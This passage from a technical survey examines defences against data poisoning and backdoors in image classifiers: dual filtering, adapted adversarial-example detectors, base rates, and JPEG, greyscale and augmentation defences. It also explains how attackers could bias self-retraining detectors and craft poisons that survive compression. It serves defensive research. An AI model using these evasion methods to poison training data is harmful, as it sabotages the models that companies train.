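After the classifier predicts a class, the output filter checks whether the input plausibly belongs to it. Each class has its own outlier detectors, trained only on clean examples of that class. One of them, the V-detector, is modelled on the immune system. It fills the space around the clean examples with small regions and flags any input that lands in one. Dasgupta and Gupta trained the detectors for the digit 0 on 1,000 clean zeros and tested them on another 500 clean zeros and 500 adversarial ones. The V-detector and two standard methods, the one-class support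 vector machine and the isolation forest, each reached 99% accuracy.

That test used a single attack, FGSM, which changes every pixel by the same amount in one step. In a comparison across eight attacks, the one-class support vector machine scored 99% against FGSM but only 42% against the Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W), which searches for the smallest change that fools the classifier. The V-detector scored between 88% and 96%. A detector that does well against one adversarial attack can fail against another, so its results on adversarial examples are a poor guide to how well it will detect poisons.

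### Retraining on accepted inputs

Dual filtering updates its filters while it runs. Images that either filter rejects go into an adversarial collection, which the system uses to search for new filter sequences and thresholds. Images that pass both go into a clean collection, which it uses to retrain the outlier detectors. The classifier does not change. Dasgupta and Gupta present the updating as a strength, because the boundary between accepted and rejected images will have moved by the time an attacker works out where it lies.

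Retraining the detectors on images they have accepted lets an attacker poison the detectors themselves. The attacker can submit images that are just normal enough to pass. These join the clean collection, and the retrained detectors then accept slightly stranger images. Repeating this could move the detectors' boundary a long way. Each wrongly accepted image affects later decisions, which doesn't happen with a fixed filter.

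Dasgupta and Gupta acknowledge that attackers could bias the updates, and add a safeguard. Before retraining, the system uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the latest inputs with all inputs so far. The test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and the paper's threshold is $1.22/\sqrt n$ for $n$ recent inputs, or about 0.039 for 1,000 inputs. An attacker who supplies 3% of those inputs can shift the distribution by at most 0.03, which is below the threshold. A patient attacker could probably continue for some time, especially as the accepted images gradually become part of the history used for comparison. The paper reports no experiment on the safeguard.

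In one experiment relevant to the retraining, the V-detector's detection rate for FGSM images rose from 86% to 93% as the researchers trained it on more clean zeros, adding 100 at each of four steps. But the researchers knew those extra images were clean. In use, the system would add images that its own filters had accepted, including any they had wrongly let through.

### What the experiments tested

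The largest experiment used 30,000 clean MNIST digits and 10,000 adversarial ones from each of three attacks: FGSM, C&W and JSMA, which changes a few influential pixels. Dasgupta and Gupta trained several standard learning algorithms to tell clean from adversarial images. A random forest was right 97.0% of the time from raw pixels, and a neural network 81.6%. With the filter statistics, both figures rose to 99.9%.

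The filter statistics are clearly useful for recognising these attacks, but the test conditions were favourable. MNIST digits have a plain black background, which makes noise easy to measure, and the learning algorithms had thousands of labelled examples of the attacks they then had to recognise.

Detection was harder on photographs. The next experiment used the cat, truck, dog and ship classes of CIFAR-10 and the gorilla and hyena classes of ImageNet, with 200 clean and 200 adversarial images in each class. In the table below, PGD is projected gradient descent, BIM similarly repeats small FGSM-like steps, and momentum BIM carries part of each step over into the next.

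| Attack | Detection rate, four CIFAR-10 classes | Detection rate, gorilla and hyena |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 92–93% | 68%, 87% |
| BIM | 71–91% | 83%, 82% |
| PGD | 90–95% | 73%, 72% |
| Momentum BIM | 90–96% | 73%, 72% |
| JSMA | 70–76% | 63%, 62% |

Detection rates for C&W images ranged from 62% to 76%. The researchers attributed some of the errors to adversarial examples that no longer worked because rounding the pixel values had erased their tiny changes. In their comparison with other detectors, dual filtering has much higher scores, including 94% against C&W on CIFAR-10 and an average of 99%, which are hard to reconcile with the earlier figures.

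All of these attacks, like DeepFool and HopSkipJump, the remaining ones in the paper, start from a trained classifier and alter the image it is about to classify. In their experiments, Dasgupta and Gupta did not poison a training set, train a network on the images that passed the filters, or measure how that network behaved.

The results still allow some guesses. Fowl and colleagues made their availability poisons with PGD at 8/255, the budget that Dasgupta and Gupta adopted for CIFAR-10. The input filters examine only the image, so they should detect these poisons about as often as they detect PGD adversarial examples. The filters should work better on this kind of poison than on others, but discarding images helps least against it. If the filters caught 92% of 50,000 poisoned photographs, the company would have only 4,000 left, all of them poisoned.

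For mislabelled examples with a trigger, the output filter looks more promising than the input filters. The input filters don't use labels, and a small patch may hardly change statistics taken over a whole image. At test time the output filter compares an image with the class the model predicts, but before training a defender could compare it with the class on its label. A frog labelled "truck" ought to stand out among trucks. This comparison requires trusted examples of every class, and it wouldn't help with clean-label poisons, which belong to the class on their label.

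### Later claims for the same filters

The Memphis group returned to poisoning in two later papers. *A Robust Framework for Adaptive Selection of Filter Ensembles* (Roy and Dasgupta, 2022) uses nested optimisation to choose the filter sequences. Its stated aim is to minimise the impact of data poisoning on learning systems. The abstract describes the experiments as preliminary and gives no figures for poisoned data.

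*Defending Learning Systems Against Mean-Shift Perturbations*, by the same two researchers, lists MetaPoison among the attacks that their filters guard against. MetaPoison is a clean-label targeted attack that crafts its poisons by simulating a few steps of the victim's training. The researchers cite validation on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images. The paper makes the group's most direct claim that its filters work on poisoned data, but the abstract gives no detection rate for MetaPoison. Judging the claim would also require knowing how many clean images the filters removed and how often the attack succeeded on a network trained on the images that remained.

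### Turning the detectors on triggers

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Detecting Malicious Examples of DNN Models*, ran a test with full results. They took four published detectors of adversarial examples and adapted them to find inputs that carry a backdoor trigger. They extended the experiments in a later version, *Can We Mitigate Backdoor Attack Using Adversarial Detection Methods?*

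The main experiments used four models, all backdoored with mislabelled images. For MNIST, the researchers added a white 4-by-4-pixel square to 6,000 of the 60,000 training images and labelled them "1". The trigger for a traffic-sign model was a white 5-by-5-pixel square. One face-recognition model responded to a coloured square and another to a watermark across the whole photograph. The triggers worked at least 97% of the time in all four models.

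The detectors ran only at test time, after the model had been trained on the poisoned images and the backdoor was in place. Each detector was used to determine whether a new input carried the trigger. Jin and colleagues assumed that the defender could inspect the model's parameters and internal values and had 1,000 clean inputs for reference.

### Why one test had to be reversed

The model-mutation detector makes many slightly altered copies of a model and checks whether they agree on an input's label. Jin and colleagues made 100 copies by adding random noise to the parameters of the later layers. For an input $x$, the label change rate $\varsigma(x)$ is the share of copies that give a different label than the original model does.

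The original detector adds a little noise to the model's parameters and flags inputs whose labels change often. Adversarial examples have a high change rate. An attacker who looks for the smallest effective alteration stops soon after the image crosses the boundary between two classes, so a slight shift in that boundary often puts the image back on the other side. Clean images usually lie farther from the boundary and keep their labels.

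Triggered images behave in the opposite way to adversarial examples. The same patch has to work on any image, so training tends to place triggered images deep inside the attacker's class. A little noise rarely changes the label of either triggered or clean images, so the original detector misses the triggered ones. Jin and colleagues increased the noise until most clean images changed label. On MNIST, this meant raising the factor that controls the noise's spread from 0.3 to 0.65. Most triggered images still kept their label, so the adapted detector flags inputs whose labels change *rarely*. With the old rule at the new noise level, the detector would reject clean inputs and let triggered ones through.

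The detector doesn't always need all the copies. It can stop early by means of a sequential test, which compares how well two change rates explain the results so far:

$$\text{ratio}=\left(\frac{p_1}{p_0}\right)^{z}\left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^{n-z}$$

Here $z$ of the $n$ copies tried so far have changed the label, $p_1$ is a rate slightly below the threshold and $p_0$ a rate slightly above it. A small ratio means the true rate is probably above the threshold. Suppose $p_1=0.4$, $p_0=0.6$, and 15 of 20 copies have changed the label. The ratio is $(2/3)^{10}$, or about 0.017. This is below the cut-off of about 0.053 for error tolerances of 5%, so the test classifies the change rate as high. The original detector then marks the input as adversarial, while the adapted one marks it as clean.

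Other researchers have found the same difference by running adversarial attacks on images that carry the trigger. According to *Adversarial-Inspired Backdoor Defense via Bridging Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, these images are harder to turn into adversarial examples. When an attack does succeed, the model is very likely to give the image's true label, so a test-time attack can partly undo a backdoor.

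### The detectors that needed no reversal

The other three detectors look at values inside the network. For these, triggered images are unusual in much the same way as adversarial ones.

The activation-space detector follows an input through the layers. At each layer, a simple classifier guesses the label from the values at that point. The guesses for a clean image soon settle on one label, while those for an adversarial or triggered image start near the true class and switch to the attacker's class later. For each layer $i$, the defender measures how often clean images switch there, $p_i$, and adds up

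$$LL_x=\sum_i\begin{cases}\log(1-p_i)&\text{if the guess stays the same at layer }i\\[2pt]\log p_i&\text{if it switches}\end{cases}$$

Where only 2% of clean images switch, a switch lowers the total by about 3.9, while staying the same lowers it by 0.02. The detector flags inputs with a very low total.

The kernel-density detector checks whether an input lies among clean examples of the class that the model assigns to it. Let $X_t$ be the clean examples of that class $t$, and $\phi(x)$ the features of $x$ in the last layer before the output. The density is

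$$KDE(x,t)=\frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{x_i\in X_t}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\phi(x_i)-\phi(x)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

An example adds almost 1 to the sum if it is nearby and almost 0 if it is distant. The parameter $\sigma$ sets what counts as near. If the model classifies an image as a "1", for example, a low density means that the image's features are unlike those of other 1s. On MNIST, Jin and colleagues found that triggered images formed a cluster completely separate from the clean digits.

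Local intrinsic dimensionality uses the same features and several other late layers, but it looks at how the distances to the $k$ nearest clean examples are spread out:

$$LID(x,t)=-\left(\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}$$

where $r_i$ is the distance to the $i$-th nearest neighbour and $r_k$ the distance to the farthest of the $k$. If a typical neighbour is half as far away as the farthest, the value is about 1.4. If it is nine tenths as far, the value is about 9.5. An image out on its own has all its neighbours at similar distances, so a high value is suspicious.

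### How well they worked

The table gives the AUROC of each detector, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The adversarial examples came from C&W.

| Model and malicious input | Model mutation | Activation space | Kernel density | Local intrinsic dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, adversarial | 0.976 | 0.999 | 0.855 | 0.925 |
| Digits, white square | 0.927 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.967 |
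| Traffic signs, adversarial | 0.939 | 0.850 | 0.795 | 0.907 |
| Traffic signs, white square | 0.818 | 0.963 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| Faces, adversarial (watermark model) | 0.849 | 0.945 | 0.780 | 0.851 |
| Faces, watermark | 0.808 | 0.957 | 0.709 | 0.759 |
| Faces, adversarial (square model) | 0.925 | 0.945 | 0.808 | 0.829 |
| Faces, coloured square | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.996 | 0.877 |

In 10 of the 16 pairs, the detector recognised triggers better than the adversarial examples it was designed for. Kernel density was nearly perfect on the three square triggers and worst of all on the watermark, where the scores for clean and triggered faces overlapped heavily. Model mutation did worse on triggers than on adversarial examples in three of the four models, even after the reversal.

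Jin and colleagues report that model mutation detects 80% to 90% of triggered inputs. They show the trade-off with false alarms as curves and don't settle on one false positive rate, so it is hard to say how many clean inputs the detectors would wrongly flag in use. A rough estimate can be made from the AUROC by assuming that the scores of clean and triggered inputs follow bell curves of equal width. To catch 95% of triggered inputs, a detector with an AUROC of 0.993 would then wrongly flag between 3% and 4% of clean ones. At 0.927 it would flag about 34%, and at 0.818 about 64%. Several detectors whose scores in the table look respectable would therefore remove a large part of the clean data.

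The later version adds two harder backdoors. In the input-aware attack, each image gets its own trigger. Hidden Trigger, the clean-label backdoor made by feature collision, keeps the patch out of the training photographs. Local intrinsic dimensionality scored at least 0.99 against both on digits and traffic signs, and 0.90 and 0.87 on faces. Activation space, which had done well against the simple squares, fell to 0.75 against Hidden Trigger on digits. The Hidden Trigger result on faces means little, because that model's accuracy on clean photographs had dropped from 95.56% to 35.63%, which a user would have noticed without a detector.

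Some detectors of adversarial examples didn't recognise poisoned data. Feature squeezing reduces the number of colours in an image or smooths it, and flags the image if the model's confidence changes much. This works on adversarial perturbations because they are delicate, but a trigger such as a white square survives smoothing, so the model's confidence doesn't change. Region-based classification, which takes a vote over noisy copies of an input, also fails because most copies of a triggered image still get the attacker's label. A detector that switches off random parts of the network worked on the large face models but couldn't tell triggered digits from clean ones.

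Dual filtering, like feature squeezing, compares images before and after smoothing, but it measures the pixels rather than the model's confidence. A sharp-edged square might show up in those measurements, so the failure of feature squeezing doesn't show that dual filtering would fail too. Nobody appears to have tested dual filtering on such a square.

### Using them on training data

Jin and colleagues recommend their approach partly for defenders who have no access to the training data. A company that has the data could train a network on it, score every training photograph with one of these detectors, discard the suspicious ones and train again. The scoring time would be manageable. On traffic signs, which are the same size as CIFAR-10 photographs, kernel density took 3.4 milliseconds per image and model mutation about 246. At those speeds, scoring 50,000 photographs would take just under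 three minutes with kernel density and about three and a half hours with model mutation.

Whether a detector of adversarial examples would recognise poisoned data depends on the poison. In the mislabelled attack, the poisoned training photographs carry the same patch as the triggered inputs at test time, so a detector that recognises one should often recognise the other. The 1,000 trusted reference images also matter a great deal. Dey and Islam tested a neighbour-based detector without such a reference set, and it was barely better than chance on features learned from poisoned labels. However, the training photographs in that attack did not carry a patch.

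The good results against Hidden Trigger are for test images with a visible patch. The experiment didn't include the poisoned training photographs, which have no visible patch, so the detector could catch nearly every attempt to activate the backdoor and still miss the photographs that created it.

A detector might flag the target of a clean-label targeted poison at test time, even though the target photograph is unaltered. If the poisoned model classifies a bird as a dog, and the bird's features are unlike those of trusted dog photographs, kernel density could flag it. This is most plausible in fine-tuning, where the features stay fixed. Jin and colleagues didn't test targeted poisons or availability poisons. Availability poisons leave these detectors with little useful information, since the network has learned the wrong features and misclassifies even the trusted images.

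Some defences use the link between adversarial and backdoor attacks to clean training data directly. *Adversarial-Inspired Backdoor Defense* isolates suspected backdoor examples during training and uses the labels that adversarial attacks produce to break the connection between trigger and target class. In tests against six backdoor attacks, models trained this way on poisoned data did better than those from existing defences. In *ABDP*, Yuan, Zhu and colleagues use untargeted adversarial attacks, which are meant to produce any wrong answer, to find out whether a trained model has a backdoor and which class it targets. They then train a clean model without needing any trusted data. Both methods attack the model to learn about the backdoor, rather than applying a test-time filter to the training set. Other detectors compare training examples with one another.

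### When poisons are rare

The detectors in this section were tested on sets with a far higher proportion of malicious images than a real training set is likely to contain. Dasgupta and Gupta used equal numbers of clean and adversarial images. Suppose a detector catches 95% of malicious images and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. In a test with 500 of each, it flags 475 malicious images and 25 clean ones, so 95% of its alarms are correct.

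Now put the same detector in front of 50,000 training photographs, of which 500 are poisoned:

| | Poisoned | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before screening | 500 | 49,500 | 50,000 |
| Removed | 475 | 2,475 | 2,950 |
| Kept | 25 | 47,025 | 47,050 |

The detector hasn't changed, but only about one in six of the photographs it flags is now poisoned. The false positive rate would have to fall below 1% for half of the discarded photographs to be poisoned.

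Losing 2,475 clean photographs would probably reduce accuracy only slightly, as Fowl and colleagues' tests with smaller training sets suggest. The 25 remaining poisons are more worrying. They make up only 0.05% of the data, which may be too little for some attacks, but the network learns the same rule from all 25 because they are mislabelled photographs with the same patch. Running the detector again with the same model and threshold would remove none of them, because their scores would not change. An attacker who knew the detector could also have chosen all 500 poisons to resemble those 25.

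## Do compression, blurring and augmentation disable poisons?

A company that can't identify the poisoned photographs, or would have none left after removing them, can instead apply a fixed transformation to all 50,000 and train on the results.

### What each transformation removes

JPEG compression separates brightness from colour, usually stores the colour at half the resolution, and cuts the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. It describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from a flat tone to a fine checkerboard. The amount of each pattern is a coefficient $c_{uv}$, which JPEG rounds to a multiple of a step size $q_{uv}$:

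$$\hat c_{uv}=q_{uv}\cdot\text{round}\!\left(\frac{c_{uv}}{q_{uv}}\right)$$

The steps are generally larger for fine patterns, which people notice less, and a lower quality setting enlarges every step. A perturbation of 8/255 concentrated on one pattern can change the coefficient for flat brightness by 64, or the coefficient for the finest pattern by about 52. At quality 10, standard software rounds the flat coefficient to multiples of 80 and the finest to multiples of 255. The flat change still alters the rounded value about four times in five, but the fine change disappears wherever the photograph has little of that pattern. At quality 90, the steps are only about 3 and 20, so both changes largely survive.

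Moderate compression therefore leaves much of the signal intact. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026), which designs protective noise against deepfakes, reports that 56.5% of high-frequency energy (the energy in fine patterns) and at least 95% of low-frequency energy survive JPEG compression at quality 50.

Greyscale conversion replaces each pixel's red, green and blue values with one weighted sum, $0.299R+0.587G+0.114B$. If a perturbation adds 8 to red and blue and subtracts 8 from green, the sum changes by about 1.4. If it adds 8 to all three, the sum changes by the full 8.

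Bit-depth reduction cuts the number of levels each colour value can take, for example from 256 to 4. A change of 8 steps then usually has no effect, because the value still rounds to the same level. If values are spread evenly, about one in eleven is close enough to the boundary between two levels to cross it, and that value changes by 85 steps.

Blurring averages each pixel with its neighbours, which weakens fine patterns but preserves broad ones. Unlike JPEG's rounding, a mild blur leaves a fainter copy of the fine pattern that the network can still learn from. This may be why blurring did so little against the poisons of Fowl and colleagues.

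Most training programs already crop and flip photographs at random, but a pattern that covers the whole picture survives both. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, trained networks on the class-targeted poison from 2021 with and without these two steps. Cropping and flipping made the poison more effective, lowering accuracy on clean photographs from 35.90% to 19.11%.

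Researchers first tried several of these transformations on adversarial examples, with modest success. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016) found that JPEG compression helped substantially when no pixel had changed by more than 1/255, but not enough to be practical when the limit was 5/255 or 10/255. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) cites an experiment in which JPEG compression at quality 10 undid at most 30% of successful FGSM examples at 16/255.

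### Why compression can work better in training

Compression has worked much better against availability poisons than it did against adversarial examples, where its record made it look like a poor way to protect training. The way these poisons work suggests a reason.

*Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (2021) argues that such poisons work because they let the network predict the label more easily than it could from the content of the photograph. As evidence, the paper reports that synthetic noise that even a linear classifier could sort by class was an effective poison. The random class patterns in Tao and colleagues' experiments seemed to work the same way.

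An availability poison has to remain easier to learn than the images' real content across many photographs, whereas an adversarial example only has to push one picture across a trained model's decision boundary. A filter can therefore succeed even if it leaves traces of the poison's pattern, as long as the real content, such as what a cat looks like, is easier to learn. The network also trains on the compressed photographs, so it can adapt to the lost detail.

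*Image Shortcut Squeezing* (2023) tested greyscale conversion, JPEG compression at quality 10 and reduction to 2 bits per colour value against 12 availability poisons. The filters run on the training photographs, and the paper compares this with compressing both the training and test photographs. On average, the method restored CIFAR-10 accuracy to 81.73%, 37.97 percentage points higher than the best earlier preprocessing.

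The paper traces the differences between poisons to the surrogate, the network that the attacker uses to craft the perturbations. Networks learn broad patterns early in training and fine ones later. A surrogate with little training therefore produces broad, low-frequency perturbations, while a fully trained one produces fine, high-frequency ones. The frequencies of poisons made without a surrogate depend on their design.

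JPEG compression disables high-frequency perturbations because its rounding removes fine patterns. It is less obvious why converting images to greyscale works against low-frequency perturbations, since greyscale doesn't filter by frequency. These perturbations seem to carry much of their signal in colour, as patches that are slightly too red or too green.

An experiment that Liu and colleagues designed for another purpose supports this. One of their augmentations randomly swaps the red, green and blue channels, which disrupts colour but leaves every spatial pattern in place. It raised accuracy above 56% for four of the poisons in the table below, the same four that greyscale counters best. Accuracy stayed below 15% for the other three.

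### Accuracy before and after

The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 test photographs in experiments by Liu and colleagues. They trained each network for 100 epochs, or passes through the training set, and used random flips and crops for the networks in the first two columns.

| Training data | No compression | Greyscale | JPEG, quality 50 | JPEG, quality 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
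| Clean | 91.45% | 88.84% | 87.87% | 83.90% |
| Error-minimising noise (EM) | 24.82% | 89.15% | 55.12% | 80.94% |
| Robust error-minimising noise (REM) | 23.24% | 69.35% | 82.85% | 82.79% |
| Neural tangent attack (NTGA) | 30.22% | 70.55% | 63.48% | 74.64% |
| Synthetic noise (SP) | 23.92% | 82.79% | 34.72% | 79.34% |
| Class-targeted adversarial examples (TAP) | 19.11% | 19.38% | 78.69% | 83.14% |
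| Self-ensemble protection (SEP) | 8.94% | 9.61% | 83.08% | 82.43% |
| Autoregressive noise (AR) | 17.57% | 38.38% | 86.53% | 83.35% |

The attacker generates EM noise using a surrogate model trained alongside it. Converting the images to greyscale restores almost all the accuracy lost to EM. TAP, the class-targeted poison of Fowl and colleagues, is crafted on a fully trained network. Greyscale has no effect on it, but JPEG at quality 10 brings accuracy within a percentage point of training on clean images compressed at the same quality. REM fits the frequency explanation less well, because both filters work on it.

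The strength of compression matters as much as the choice of filter. Against TAP, JPEG gave 20.10% accuracy at quality 90, 64.80% at quality 70 and 82.14% at quality 40. Testing only light compression would have made JPEG look ineffective. In Fowl and colleagues' 2021 comparison, no defence restored full accuracy, but they did not test JPEG or greyscale.

A company that doesn't know which poison it faces could use JPEG at quality 10, which gave at least 74% accuracy on every poison in the table. If the data were clean, this filter would lower accuracy by about 7.5 points. A company with a small trusted test set could instead train once with each filter and keep the model that is most accurate on that set.

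Adversarial training gives similar results on many of these poisons. *FUSE* (Cai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that adversarial training reaches 84.80% accuracy on data poisoned with error-minimising noise and 83.17% with autoregressive noise, compared with 84.99% on clean data. *Image Shortcut Squeezing* reports a slightly higher average for its own method than for adversarial training, with about a seventh of the training time. It used 60 epochs for the compressed data and 100 for adversarial training.

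The two defences differ more when a poison exceeds the norm bound that adversarial training assumes. One-Pixel Shortcut changes a single pixel in each photograph, by far more than 8/255. In tests by Cai and colleagues, adversarial training left accuracy at 11.08%. CutMix, which pastes part of one photograph over another, raised accuracy from 15.56% to 76.40%, and cutout, which erases part of a photograph, raised it to 61.68%. Both often remove the altered pixel. Against perturbations spread over the whole photograph, neither raised accuracy above 27%.

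### Mixing photographs during training

CutMix and cutout are augmentations, which the training program applies afresh each time it uses a photograph. Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020), in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, tested them on poisons that affect only part of the training set. They also tested mixup, which blends two photographs and their labels:

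$$\tilde x=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j$$

Here $\lambda$ is a random weight between 0 and 1, so a blend might be 70% dog and 30% ship, with a label in the same proportions. CutMix also mixes the labels, but in proportion to the area each photograph occupies.

Targeted poisons depend on a small, odd-shaped region of input space in which the network misclassifies the target. Mixup trains the network to change its output gradually between training examples, which makes such regions harder to form. It also weakens the perturbation, because in a set with 1% poisons, a poisoned photograph is almost always mixed with a clean one.

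The researchers used Witches' Brew, the gradient-matching attack, against a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The attacker could alter 500 images by up to 16/255, twice the usual limit. In the adaptive version, the attacker crafted the poisons on a network trained with the same defence. The defences ran only during training. Each figure is an average over 20 runs.

| Defence | Attack success, basic | Attack success, adaptive | Clean accuracy |
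|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops only | 90% | 90% | 92.08% |
| Mixup, two photographs | 45% | 72% | 91.50% |
| Mixup, four photographs | 5% | 55% | 87.45% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.62% |
| Cutout | 60% | 81.25% | 91.64% |
| MaxUp with cutout | 5% | 20% | 86.05% |
| DP-SGD, more noise | 1% | 40% | 81.62% |

MaxUp makes several augmented copies of each photograph and trains on the one with the highest loss. It was the most effective defence against the adaptive attack, but it lowered accuracy by about six points. Four-way mixup lowered accuracy by more than four points. The title's claim of no accuracy trade-off holds only for the milder augmentations, against which the adaptive attack still succeeded at least 60% of the time.

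In the CutMix row, the adaptive attack succeeds less often than the basic one (60% versus 75%). This doesn't help the defender, because an attacker who knows about CutMix can still use the basic attack. The difference may also be chance, since 20 runs are too few to distinguish these rates reliably.

Borgnia and colleagues also tested a backdoor that put a 4-by-4-pixel patch on correctly labelled photographs of one class. When every photograph in the class carried the patch, CutMix cut attack success from 100% to 36% and raised clean accuracy from 85% to 94%. Without CutMix, the network apparently relied on the patch to recognise the class and failed to recognise clean photographs of it. Mixup had no effect on this attack, probably because the patch remains visible when images are blended. When a tenth of the class carried the patch, attack success was 57% with neither defence, 42% with mixup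 and 23% with CutMix.

Mixup did far less against availability poisons. In tests by Liu and colleagues, networks trained with it reached only 20.30% accuracy on TAP and 10.48% on SEP, although they reached 48.26% on error-minimising noise. When every photograph is poisoned, both images in each blend carry a shortcut. The blend contains two faint patterns, and its label weights their two classes in the same proportions, so the network can still learn from the patterns.

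### Learning which transformations to use

Some defenders let an algorithm choose the augmentations. Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026), in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, first train a surrogate $f_w$ on the poisoned photographs until it relies on the shortcut. They then search for a combination of transformations $T_\theta$ that most confuses it:

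$$\max_\theta\ L\big(f_w(T_\theta(x)),y\big)-\lambda_1\|\phi(T_\theta(x))-\phi(x)\|_2^2-\lambda_2\|T_\theta(x)-x\|_2^2$$

The first term rewards transformations that break the shortcut. The other two, weighted by $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, penalise changes to the picture, measured in the features $\phi$ of a separate network and in pixels. The search covers up to 18 operations, including rotation, shearing, blurring and colour changes.

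When Dang and colleagues trained normally with the transformations their method found, accuracy was only about 25%. They then adopted a schedule from an earlier defence, UEraser. For some epochs, the program makes several transformed copies of each photograph and trains on the one with the highest loss, much as MaxUp does. This raised accuracy to 80.0% on error-minimising noise and 85.88% on NTGA, compared with 77.29% and 80.28% for randomly chosen transformations.

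The gain doesn't extend to every poison. Random choice did better on autoregressive noise and on DeepConfuse, for which the researchers reused the set of operations they had chosen for error-minimising noise. That set leaves out greyscale conversion, which alone gave 89.15% on the same kind of noise in Liu and colleagues' tests. The set-ups differ, but a learned search doesn't seem to work better than choosing an operation based on the poison's known weakness. It can also take much longer. Dang and colleagues report that UEraser raises training from 30 epochs to 200.

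### Poisons built to survive compression

Designers of unlearnable data have responded by simulating these transformations while they craft the noise. JPEG is hard to simulate this way because it rounds coefficients. A tiny change to a coefficient usually leaves the rounded value the same, which gives the optimiser no direction to follow. Differentiable JPEG replaces the rounding with a smooth approximation. *Reversible Unlearnable Examples* (2026) reports that compression raised accuracy on four poisons by 38% on average, and that crafting with differentiable JPEG made its own poison substantially more resistant. *ARMOR* (2025) does something similar for augmentation, using an algorithm to select which augmentations to simulate during crafting.

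Liu and colleagues took a cheaper route, which they call PIL. They train a linear classifier $f_{\text{lin}}$ on clean photographs and use it to find a perturbation $\delta$ that minimises

$$\lambda\,L_{\text{CE}}\big(f_{\text{lin}}(\delta),\,y\big)+(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{KL}}\big(f_{\text{lin}}(x-\delta),\,\tfrac1k\mathbf 1\big)$$

The published, poisoned photograph is $x-\delta$. The first term makes the perturbation alone reveal the label $y$. The second makes the linear classifier rate all $k$ classes equally likely for the published photograph. Crafting the noise for all of CIFAR-10 took about 41 seconds, compared with 15 hours for REM.

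A ResNet-18 trained on this data reached 12.87% accuracy, and converting the images to greyscale raised that only to 17.01%. JPEG compression raised it to 50.87% at quality 50 and 76.71% at quality 10. Adversarial training worked better, restoring accuracy to 83.36% with a perturbation budget of 4/255, half the attacker's.

In their work on FUSE, Cai and colleagues first applied a low-pass filter, which deletes all patterns finer than a chosen cut-off, to training photographs with older poisons. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the filter raised accuracy on one poison from 2.62% to 56.23%, close to the 63.20% for clean data with the same filter. On CIFAR-10, the best recovery for a ResNet-18 was 54.16%, far below the clean figure of 90.41%, and accuracy on error-minimising noise recovered only to 23.56%. The filter therefore works much better against some poisons than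 others, as one would expect if some poisons already use broad patterns.

The researchers crafted their own poison by deleting a random band of frequencies at each step and requiring the rest of the photograph to remain unlearnable, so that the attacker couldn't rely on any one band. A ResNet-18 trained on the poisoned data reached 9.41% accuracy without a filter and 10.13% after low-pass filtering. Without the random deletion, accuracy after filtering rose to 57.35%. This is good evidence for the frequency explanation, because changing how the attacker used frequencies changed the filter's effect.

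FUSE also resisted adversarial training, which reached only 10.80%. If the defender's budget covered the perturbation, Tao and colleagues' theorem implies that the network failed to fit the poisoned photographs robustly. The 10.80% result comes from FUSE's designers and is striking enough to need an independent test.

Even FUSE lost much of its effect under heavy compression. With JPEG compression and a low-pass filter, accuracy rose from 25.41% at quality 50 to 54.56% at quality 10, compared with 82.24% for clean photographs treated the same way.

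Reported accuracy for the same poison can differ widely between papers. The benchmark *APBench*, which covers availability poisons and defences, was created in response. For synthetic linearly separable noise and JPEG at quality 50, Liu and colleagues report 34.72% and Cai and colleagues 76.57%. Cai and colleagues tested a stronger defence, because they added the low-pass filter, which by itself had raised accuracy to 54.16%. At quality 10 the two papers' results are close, at 79.34% and 82.03%.

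### Partly poisoned data and pretrained models

Most of these experiments assume that the attacker has poisoned every photograph and that the company trains from scratch. When only some photographs are poisoned, availability poisons do little harm to the model. Liu and colleagues got 88.56% accuracy by training on only the clean 40% of a training set, and adding the other 60% in poisoned form made almost no difference. They found that clean and poisoned photographs change the network's parameters in nearly perpendicular directions, so learning from one hardly affects learning from the other. In this case, a filter mainly lets the company make use of the protected photographs, since the model already works without them.

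A company that starts from a pretrained model may not need a filter either. Cai and colleagues took CLIP, a public model trained on pictures and captions, and fine-tuned part of it on poisoned CIFAR-10 photographs. Accuracy was 90.52% with clean data. Five older poisons lowered it by less than one point, and FUSE lowered it by 4.28 points.

*When Priors Backfire* (2026) describes a poison called BAIT that targets pretrained models. It kept the accuracy of an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 close to chance at most JPEG qualities but weakened at quality 10. The paper discounts that setting because it leaves visible artefacts, but someone who only wants to train a classifier may not care how the pictures look. Clean photographs compressed that heavily still gave between 82% and 84% accuracy in tests by Cai and Liu and their colleagues.

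## Do generative models that purify images remove poisons?

A purifier removes detail from an image, as compression does, but then uses a generative model to fill in what a natural photograph would probably contain. In all the experiments below, the purifier processed the training photographs but not the test photographs.

### How noise and reconstruction remove a perturbation

The defender first mixes each training photograph $x$ with random noise. Because $\sigma^2=(1-\alpha_t)/\alpha_t$, the noising formula given earlier simplifies to

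$$x_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,\big(x+\sigma\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big)$$

Apart from an overall scaling, the noisy picture is the photograph with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ added to every value. Hong and colleagues use pixel values from −1 to 1, so the noise is typically about 13 brightness steps at $\sigma=0.1$, 32 at $\sigma=0.25$ and 128 at $\sigma=1.0$. Their attackers could change each value by 16 steps, twice the common budget, which they considered too easy to defend against.

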